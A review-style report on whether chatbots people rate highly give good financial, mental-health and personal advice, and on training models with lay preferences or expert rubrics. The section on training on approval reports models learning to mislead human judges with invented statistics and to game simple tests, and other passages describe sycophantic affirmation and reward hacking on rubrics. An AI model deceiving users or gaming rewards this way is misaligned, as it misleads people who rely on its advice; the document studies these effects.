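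The evidence that the extroverted adviser gave worse advice is weaker. Average agreement between users' rankings and the expert's was 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one, and the researchers report no significance test for the difference. With only four shares to rank, each person's score is very noisy. If everyone had ranked the shares at random, the averages of two groups of about 30 people would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

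The conversations provide some supporting evidence. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, and the researchers found that it tended to dwell on a share's attractions and overlook serious drawbacks. Seven of the 31 participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the other adviser as analytical but less confident. As in the earlier experiment that trained models to be warm, the friendlier adviser differed in content as well as manner.

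A study of this size can show that a popular adviser need not be more helpful, since nothing suggests that the extroverted adviser improved anyone's choices. It can't establish that people generally prefer worse advisers, or how much worse their choices would be. The researchers calculated that they needed 29 people to detect differences in ratings, but that calculation doesn't apply to differences in how well people ranked the shares. They also compared averages for each adviser and did not report whether the more satisfied individuals ranked the shares better. A larger study of the same design could answer that last question.

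### Ratings that predict other ratings

In a larger experiment, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tested how the style of financial advice affects ratings when the recommendation stays the same. The researchers gave 285 US adults four money problems each, from a set of eight that included credit card debt and travel insurance. Each problem came with one piece of advice, written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or a member of an online community. GPT-5.3 Instant wrote the AI version, and the researchers wrote the others by hand to match its facts and main reasoning. Some participants saw the correct source, some saw no source, and some saw a wrong one.

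Participants found the planner's style clearer and better suited to the situation than the AI style, and less likely to be harmful or misleading. When they saw all three versions of the advice on a new problem, 47.4% ranked the planner's first, 29.1% the online community's and 23.5% the AI's. Only 7.0% said the displayed source had influenced their ranking, but an "expert" label made the source seem more knowledgeable, and this effect did not depend on the style.

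Perceived quality was the best predictor of trust. When someone rated an answer's quality one standard deviation higher, their trust was 0.61 standard deviations higher, after allowing for their other judgements of the answer. Trust was in turn the best predictor of intended reliance, meaning how comfortable people would feel following the advice, with a coefficient of 0.59. Together, these judgements explained 82.9% of the variation in intended reliance, compared with 14.8% for the style, the label, the type of problem and people's familiarity with it.

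People answered these questions one after another about the same text, so part of the link probably reflects a general good impression. Kapadia and colleagues do not claim that quality ratings cause trust, or that trust causes reliance, and they measured intentions. They had checked the AI's answers for accuracy before writing the other versions, so participants saw no deliberately bad advice and the experiment can't show whether their reliance was justified. A wrong answer written like a financial planner's might have been trusted just as much.

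### When money is at stake

People don't always do what they say they intend to do, so some researchers pay people according to what they choose. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

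People rated the chatbot about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers for both trustworthiness and quality of advice. But they decided to give £25.80 on average after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a human adviser and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. Despite its high ratings, the chatbot did not clearly change people's decisions, perhaps because it seldom encouraged them to change their minds. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

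When the researchers asked the model directly what to do with the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70. As with the Oxford chatbots, testing the model by itself gave a poor picture of the advice people received. But the experiment can't show whether people decided well, because there is no correct amount to give to charity.

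The quality of pension investments can be measured to some extent. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Participants then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise their choice. Their bonus, up to 30,000 won (about $20), depended on the portfolio's simulated performance. The recommendations dated from spring 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo produced an aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o a cautious one from the same information.

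After seeing the advice, 81% changed their portfolio, and those who did moved about halfway towards the recommendation on average. As a result, people given the aggressive advice ended up with 1.2 percentage points more expected annual return and 2.1 points more volatility than those given the cautious advice. But there was no detectable difference in the Sharpe ratio, which measures the extra return a portfolio earns for the risk it takes.

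All participants received AI advice, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. The researchers calculated that participants' portfolios earned slightly more for their risk after the advice than before. That gain disappears if the products' returns are even modestly correlated, as the returns of real investments often are.

Choi and colleagues asked people to compare their original portfolio with the AI's, though not how satisfied they were. Of all participants, 27% believed that their own portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who wrongly believed this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. People can therefore underrate financial advice as well as overrate it. However, the researchers asked for the comparison after people had made their decision, so some may have been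 justifying their choice.

### Cases where advice improved choices

People who trust an adviser more do better if the advice is good. In October and November 2021, Yang, Bauer and colleagues gave 130 customers of a German savings bank €100 to invest in each of ten personal loans (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025). The researchers used a lottery to decide whose results to pay out. The advice came from a program that predicted whether borrowers would default, or from a banker who had used that program. Both sources were right about seven of the ten loans.

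When a banker was involved, customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often than with the program alone, and their payoffs were 44.9% higher. The percentage gain in euros was probably smaller, because the researchers analysed the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to total losses. If a defaulted loan paid nothing, avoiding about eight more defaults per hundred loans would be enough to produce the 44.9% figure, but would add only about €8 to the average payoff.

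In a follow-up online experiment, the banker's involvement seemed to work by making people more comfortable relying on the advice, not by making them think it was more accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the predictions were unreliable. Their program was not a chatbot, and every group received advice, so the study shows the value of following this advice more closely but not the value of receiving it at all.

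Some evidence suggests that language models can help with the underlying judgements. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* summarises a December 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues, who tested AI summaries of companies' calls with investors. Compared with reading the transcripts, summaries matched to the reader's knowledge improved forecasts of the next year's earnings by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for unsophisticated ones, who most needed the help. However, a better earnings forecast does not guarantee a better investment.

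A chatbot may also persuade people to start investing. *The Double-Edged Mind*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, reports an experiment with 374 people and real incentives. Those with a chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested, but the researchers conclude that chatbots strengthen people's habit of seeking confirmation of what they already believe. Entering the market could be sensible for someone with decades until retirement but a mistake for someone who needs the money next year.

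Whether people should follow a general chatbot's advice also depends on what they ask. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) describes a working paper in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok recommended small, risky portfolios and favoured large technology companies getting a lot of media attention. Winder and Hildebrand's *Biased echoes* likewise reports that language models reinforce private investors' biases and increase the risk of their portfolios.

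*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that language models advised men to hold more of their money in shares than they advised women to. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers changed only the gender label on otherwise identical prompts. A user who sees only their own answer cannot notice this difference.

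Robo-advisers, specialised programs that build or manage a portfolio for a client, have a better record. Choi and colleagues cite research by Rossi and Utkus, which found that robo-advisers improved investors' diversification and the return they earned for the risk they took. The gains were larger for investors who started with less diversified portfolios.

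## Do chatbots that people like improve mental health and well-being?

Some chatbots reduce symptoms of depression by a small to moderate amount over a few weeks. How much people like a chatbot seems to be a weak predictor of whether it will help them, though few researchers have compared the two. The comparison is harder than in law or finance, where a court or a bank records the outcome, because researchers usually measure depression or well-being by questioning the same person who rated the chatbot. Someone who enjoyed the conversations may report feeling better partly for that reason.

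### Symptoms, satisfaction, alliance and mood

Many trials measure depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms. People rate how often each one has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with totals up to 21. The WHO-5 has five questions about well-being, and a higher score is better.

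To compare trials that use different questionnaires, researchers calculate an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. An effect size of 0.3 means that chatbot users scored 0.3 standard deviations better than the control group on average. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen chatbot user would then score better than a randomly chosen control about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect.

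Satisfaction scores measure whether people enjoyed a chatbot, found it helpful or would use it again. The "working alliance", a measure from psychotherapy research, covers the bond a patient feels with a therapist and how far they agree on the goals and tasks of therapy. Chatbot companies adopted it early. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) used it to compare users' bonds with the chatbot Woebot to the bonds people form in therapy with humans. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) found that users gave the chatbot Wysa an average alliance score of 3.64 out of 5 within five days of installing it. The average was higher three days later, but only 226 of the 1,205 users answered again, and those who disliked Wysa had probably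 stopped using it.

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people discussed emotional topics with a chatbot while 193 others wrote journal entries on the same topics. The chatbot users were happier afterwards, especially on gloomy topics such as guilt or depression. The chatbot's tone was more positive than the user's in 90% of conversations, and on gloomy topics users' messages became more cheerful as the conversation went on. The researchers measured happiness right after each conversation, so the study doesn't show whether anyone felt better the next day.

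### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built by further training a language model on mental health conversations selected by experts. Heinz and colleagues published the results in March 2025, and National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* critically appraises them. The 210 participants had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to C4TBH's *randomized trial of a generative ai chatbot for mental health treatment*. They randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot for four weeks, with daily reminders, and 104 to a waitlist.

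Therabot users' PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.13 points on average over the four weeks, compared with 2.63 points on the waitlist. By eight weeks, scores had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot, by 0.84 and 0.82 standard deviations at four weeks. These effects are large, though each estimate is uncertain by about half a standard deviation either way.

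Clinicians usually regard a five-point fall on the PHQ-9 as a meaningful improvement. The average Therabot user improved by more than that, but much of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, since the waitlist group improved more than half as much by eight weeks. On average, Therabot users improved by about 3.5 points more than the waitlist group.

People also liked Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional. Their alliance scores were similar to those of patients in outpatient therapy, and they sent it 260 messages on average. But Dartmouth and the National Elf Service give only averages, and do not say whether the people who felt closest to Therabot improved the most. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can be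 both popular and effective, but other popular chatbots may not help their users.

Therabot also had human supervision, which most chatbots lack. Staff checked its replies after it sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The trial therefore doesn't show how Therabot would perform without that supervision.

### What a waitlist leaves out

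A waitlist group shows how much people improve with time alone. Trials need this comparison because people tend to join when they feel unusually bad, and many feel better a few weeks later whatever they do. *Anna vs. Judith* describes a trial of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety disorder. Users of one therapy improved by 0.71 standard deviations on the GAD-7, a measure of general anxiety, but the difference from the waitlist was only 0.12, well within what chance would produce.

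Comparing a chatbot with a waitlist can exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. People who receive a chatbot also receive attention, a routine, a reason to reflect on their feelings and a reason to expect improvement. They know they are getting the treatment, and they score their own symptoms. People on the waitlist may be disappointed, or may put off seeking other help because they have been promised a chatbot later. These differences widen the gap between the groups even if the chatbot's therapy does nothing.

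An active control group, which does something else that could plausibly help, reduces the problem. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) ran a small trial with both kinds of control, described in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. Between November 2024 and February 2025 they recruited 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, 44 people used ChatMind, an app that delivers a short form of talking therapy, and 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT (mostly GPT-4o) about whatever was bothering them. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires.

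Compared with the questionnaire group, PHQ-9 depression scores improved by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Because the two results were so similar, ChatMind's therapeutic method may not explain the improvement. Any supportive conversation might help, or people might report feeling better because they were given something to do. On a second depression questionnaire, the benefits were 0.25 and 0.12 and could be due to chance. Anxiety and well-being did not improve significantly either.

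The trial is too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good, since a true difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction would fit the data. More people completed all nine sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%), but the ChatGPT group didn't improve detectably more.

### Results from many trials together

Meta-analyses combine the results of separate trials into one average. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials of chatbots that write their own replies. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 trials that used the PHQ-9. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and *The Effectiveness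 of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* covers teenagers and young adults. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises earlier reviews, and the relevant one covers 18 trials. In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbot, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Review | Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 0.30 (0.004 to 0.59) for all symptoms together | Included in the same figure |
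| Huang and colleagues | 11 | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | Not pooled |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | 10 for depression, 8 for anxiety | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* | 17 comparisons | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | Not shown here |
| Earlier review in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | 18 | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) |

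The average improvements in depression are fairly consistent, at a quarter to half of a standard deviation, and those in anxiety are smaller. In the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, students who used Woebot for two weeks also improved on depression, by about 0.44 standard deviations compared with students given only information, but did not differ on anxiety, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Woebot worked largely from scripts, so a chatbot can help without holding a fluent conversation. The reviews disagree about whether newer chatbots do better. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which generative chatbots reduced depression more than scripted ones, but in the review of young people the generative chatbots' benefit was not statistically significant.

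The average effect is a poor guide to how well any particular chatbot works. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.85, which would be serious harm, to 1.67, which would be an enormous benefit. The range is so wide partly because the trials differ so much. One measured anxiety in people using a chatbot to practise spoken English, and another used ChatGPT to answer patients' questions before knee surgery. The review found that chatbots built for company and emotional support reduced symptoms more than chatbots built for specific tasks. This favours likeable chatbots, but the comparison is between trials with different participants, so the chatbots' social manner may not be the cause.

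The benefits may also fade. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 review that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at three-month follow-up. Most of the trials lasted two to eight weeks.

### Do the people who like a chatbot most improve most?

Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, compared ratings and symptoms for the same people. The researchers work for Spring Health, which developed the chatbot. Between September and November 2025, the company paid 125 American adults with at least mild anxiety or depression to use it for two weeks. Among those with depressive symptoms, the average score on an eight-question version of the PHQ-9 fell from 10.14 to 8.84. The study had no control group, so how much of that improvement the chatbot caused is unknown.

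Users rated the chatbot after their first conversation, and the researchers correlated those ratings with each person's later change in symptoms. People improved more if they felt the chatbot understood their concerns (a correlation of 0.22), seemed professional (0.25) or gave personalised replies (0.29). A correlation of 0.29 means the rating accounts for about 8% of the variation in improvement. Ratings of trust, emotional safety, comfort in sharing and feeling heard did not correlate significantly with improvement.

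People rated the chatbot before most of their improvement, so the ratings don't just reflect help they had already received. But hopeful people may both give higher ratings and recover faster. The study also had only about 110 people, too few to establish that feeling understood matters more than feeling heard.

People reported a stronger working alliance with the chatbot above all when they felt heard and emotionally safe, but neither of those first impressions predicted fewer symptoms. Alliance scores were also closely correlated (0.81) with a general score for how acceptable people found the chatbot, so in this study a high alliance score was mostly a sign that people liked the chatbot. The researchers did not test whether the alliance score itself predicted improvement.

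Huang and colleagues also compared trials, scoring each chatbot from 1 to 5 on features such as how well it responded to emotions. People were more likely to complete a course with the emotionally responsive chatbots, but the link between these features and symptoms was less consistent. A pleasant chatbot may keep people talking without making the conversations more useful. Whether people like a chatbot still matters, because someone who gives up after a day can't benefit from the rest of the course.

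### Advice on everyday problems

Most people who take a personal problem to a chatbot use a general one such as ChatGPT, and many are not ill. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline, and compared two popular replies to each post with answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters, who were used to giving advice as teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and the like, ranked both models above even the most popular Reddit reply without knowing the sources. The models' lead was larger when the raters judged which advice would bring the most long-term benefit.

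The experienced advisers also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. Many ChatGPT users shared this preference and had asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back after GPT-5 replaced it. But nobody followed the advice in this study, so the advisers could only guess at its long-term benefit.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. People followed advice on serious problems almost as readily as on minor ones, and 62% of those who rated their problem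 as very severe reported following it.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, mental health and well-being into one score. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies (−0.09). By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). About 6% to 8% of people in every group got noticeably worse on short screening questions for depression or anxiety, so the advice did not seem to cause individual harm that the averages did not show.

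People's own reports were more favourable. Those who had followed the advice gave higher ratings than those who had not, by about one point on a five-point scale, for how much better it had made them feel, and their well-being had improved more. But people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies reported just as much benefit. Probably those who were ready to make a change both followed the advice and felt better, whatever the advice was about. A company that surveyed only the users who had followed its advice would miss this and conclude that the advice worked.

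Immediately after the chat, people rated how concrete, safe and valuable the advice was, but these ratings did not predict whether they followed it. Their stated intention to follow the advice and how surprising they found it did predict this. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice when the chatbot flattered them more.

In this experiment, talking to a chatbot about a problem for 20 minutes did no more for people's well-being weeks later than talking to one about a hobby. This doesn't show that AI advice is useless. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the researchers could not compare its effect with no conversation at all. Participants had only one chat, and they were not chosen because they were in distress. A safety filter also replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them, although only 22 participants would have received one.

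Personalised advice did slightly better than general advice in the same experiment. When GPT-4o had access to people's details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% otherwise, and their well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher, though still no higher than in the hobby group. In a Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations, knew people's answers to a long survey, or had neither. Repeated use affected how useful, competent and close people found the chatbot more than personalisation did, but personalisation did affect how much they disclosed and how receptive they were to the advice. The study measured people's relationship with the chatbot and not their mental health, so it can't show whether the more personal advice was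 better for them.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Repeated use also changes how much people like a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 Meta model, that differed in how strongly they behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to friendly, self-disclosing behaviour, and added or subtracted it in measured amounts. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

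The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month except where it says otherwise.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging (0 to 100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable (0 to 100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful (0 to 100) | +0.2, could be chance |
| Mood after a chat | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points |
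| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The friendlier versions were more likeable and briefly lifted people's mood, but didn't improve their mental health. The confidence intervals are narrow, so the study probably did not miss a benefit large enough to matter. People found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because they came to find the colder versions more engaging. Yet over the month, people in all groups became sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the friendlier versions. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

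Helpfulness ratings were a better guide than likeability ratings to whether the chatbot did people good. Participants rated the friendlier versions no more helpful, and those versions did not help them more. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy. Those who discussed emotions rated the chatbot slightly more likeable but 4.3 points less helpful, and ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations). These differences are small, and it may be easier for a chatbot to be helpful about policy. Still, a company that wants to know whether its chatbot does people good should probably ask users after several weeks whether it was helpful, rather than whether they enjoyed the first chat.

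### Contact with other people

A chatbot that encourages people to connect with their friends may do better than one that acts as a friend itself. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot recommends activities such as paying someone a compliment or keeping a gratitude journal. In autumn 2024, the study randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or join a waitlist. Students with the app reported more positive feelings by the end (effect size 0.33). Their loneliness fell slightly faster, their sense of belonging grew slightly more, and their mindfulness held steady while the waitlist group's declined.

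Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not improve detectably. Yet 58% of students mentioned better overall well-being when asked an open question about using the app. Most of the students were not ill to begin with, so their symptoms had little room to improve, and general well-being may be the fairer test. But most of the gains were only just statistically significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the dozen or so outcomes tested. As in other trials that used a waitlist, students may have responded to having any new activity, which Cachia and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

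Evidence on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, is less encouraging. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The link was weak, and the researchers measured all three things in the same survey, so having little company may lead people to use chatbots rather than result from using them. Nothing in the results suggests that the heaviest users were better off for using chatbots, although 331 of the 439 were still using Character.AI, which a company might well read as satisfaction.

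## Should models be trained on lay preferences or on expert rubrics?

A company that measures success by user satisfaction may also train its next model on it. For advice on health, law and money, expert rubrics seem safer than lay preferences as the main training signal, because lay people accept most inaccurate answers and models trained on human approval have become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But models trained on rubrics tend to pad their answers with whatever the rubric lists. Nobody appears to have trained the same model both ways and compared the decisions lay users made after reading its advice.

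### How a preference becomes a reward

Suppose a chatbot could send Ruth one of two answers about her headache. Answer A is short and advises her to go to hospital by ambulance. Answer B is long and reassuring. It includes a question about when the pain began, but advises her that she probably has a migraine and can rest. The developer shows both answers to lay raters, and 70% prefer B.

The model that predicts such choices, called a reward model, gives each answer a reward, r, that satisfies:

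P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_A − r_B))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula predicts an even split. To predict that 70% prefer B, r_B must exceed r_A by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A real reward model learns from thousands of pairs, often with one rater each, so it picks up features that raters tend to prefer, such as length and reassurance, and rewards them in answers to questions that nobody has rated.

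Training a model to earn higher rewards usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty has strength β, training to convergence multiplies the odds of giving B rather than A by exp(0.85/β). A chatbot that originally gave each answer half the time would give B 70% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it would give B about 4,800 times for every A, although 30% of the raters preferred A, the ambulance answer.

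### How a rubric becomes a reward

Experts assign points to each criterion in a rubric. A grader, usually another language model, marks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends her to emergency care | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Asks how quickly the headache came on | +5 | Not met | Met |
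| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Reassures her falsely | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 13/18 | 0/18 |

In training, the chatbot writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores them, and the answers that score above the group's average become more likely. At β = 0.1, scores of 0.72 for answer A and 0 for the other answer would favour A by about 1,400 to 1.

Small choices in the formula affect how heavily it penalizes a bad answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that also awards points for faults avoided and divides by all the points, positive and negative. A would then score 21/26 and B 8/26. A blank page would also score 8/26, because it would earn the points for not giving reassurance.

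*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) divides the total by the positive points, as in the table, but raises any score below 0 to 0. If B had also failed to ask about onset, its total would have been −5, but its training score would not have changed. A developer who wants to penalize dangerous answers more than useless ones has to allow negative scores.

### Training on approval

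In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effects of training models for human approval. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for preference training. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small 2023 model, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One version's reward model was trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Another's was trained on people's judgements of answers to the same kind of question. In a third experiment, the researchers trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because the human checkers mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

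People judged the model's outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The passages were several thousand words long, so the judges could not check everything.

| Training signal | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
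| Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Simple tests of programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the second row, the judges chose between two possible answers and ended up less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, so they had not become lazier. The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing authoritative-sounding statistics.

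When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The approval signal was therefore probably the cause, rather than training in general. The models were small and the tasks were not personal advice, so the effect may differ in size for current chatbots, but training on approval creates the same incentive wherever raters can't check an answer.

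### Do doctors prefer different answers?

The choice between training on lay preferences and on expert rubrics matters mainly if lay people and doctors often prefer different answers. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,034 medical comparisons from public preference data, mostly labelled by general users, and had three physicians label each one again. The physicians agreed with the original choice 60% to 64% of the time.

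Physicians also disagreed with each other. All three made the same choice on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. A lay choice therefore predicts a physician's preference less well than another physician's choice does, but only by six to ten percentage points. Users may have judged better than the physicians in part of that gap, because they knew what they wanted from their own questions.

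Training on lay preferences is risky even though the gap is small. Both answers in a pair are often acceptable, so it matters little who chooses between them. The danger is in the few cases where one answer is wrong but reads well. Training pushes the model toward such answers, because winning approval without being right is often the easiest way to raise the reward.

Lay preferences are also cheap. The public sources held 103,575 questions with paired answers, of which the researchers kept only the medical ones. GPT-5.1 drafted the rubrics, but turning the 7,034 medical pairs into rubrics still took 632 hours of physicians' time and cost about $15,000. At about five minutes per example, the physicians cannot have rethought each rubric from scratch, and they accepted three-quarters of the rubric sets after a single round of revision.

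### Who writes and marks the rubrics?

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, set the pattern for many later tests. Its criteria came from 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a Chinese counterpart in which an answer gets no credit unless it meets at least 10 of its 30 criteria. For law and finance, 182 professionals wrote both the questions and the criteria in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025).

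| | HealthBench | *ClinConsensus* | Akyürek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Health | Health, in Chinese | Law and finance |
| Cases | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,100 |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 75,000 | 19,356 |
| Grader | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 and a small model supervised by physicians | o4-mini |

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's marks agreed with physicians' marks about as much as two physicians' marks agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Akyürek and colleagues got a similar result on 101 tasks, with agreement of 0.60 between o4-mini and the experts and 0.59 between two experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An independent expert also endorsed 93.9% of the criteria.

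Matching physicians' marks is a modest achievement for GPT-4.1, because physicians disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 physician marks behind OpenAI's check. Those marks covered 34 general criteria, so the check is weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 marks the thousands of criteria written for single cases. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the answers they marked. They disagreed most often over whether an answer had asked for enough context (30.0%) and over emergency referrals (25.8%), the two things Ruth most needs a chatbot to get right.

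Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Lay users often leave out important facts, as the Oxford transcripts showed, so expert judgement is probably least consistent on the kind of message they send. Asking doctors to assess fuller conversations would help somewhat, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

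AI graders can also be stricter than doctors. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online consultations, had physicians and AI graders mark the same answers with the same rubrics. GPT-5 agreed with the physicians less about whether an answer contained something good (0.77) than about whether it contained something bad (0.92), because the physicians awarded points more readily.

In law and finance, experts wrote many of the questions that count as lay questions, based on their ideas of what lay people ask. Akyürek and colleagues classed 47% of the legal questions and 26% of the financial ones as coming from non-experts, but professionals wrote all of them. A professional would rarely send the single word "divorce", as some users of the Czech legal service did. The best models of 2025 earned about half the available points on the full set, so the criteria were hard to meet even when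 a professional had written the question.

### Do the gains show up outside the rubric?

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first experiments that trained a model directly on rubrics. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
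| An AI judge's overall score | 23.9% |
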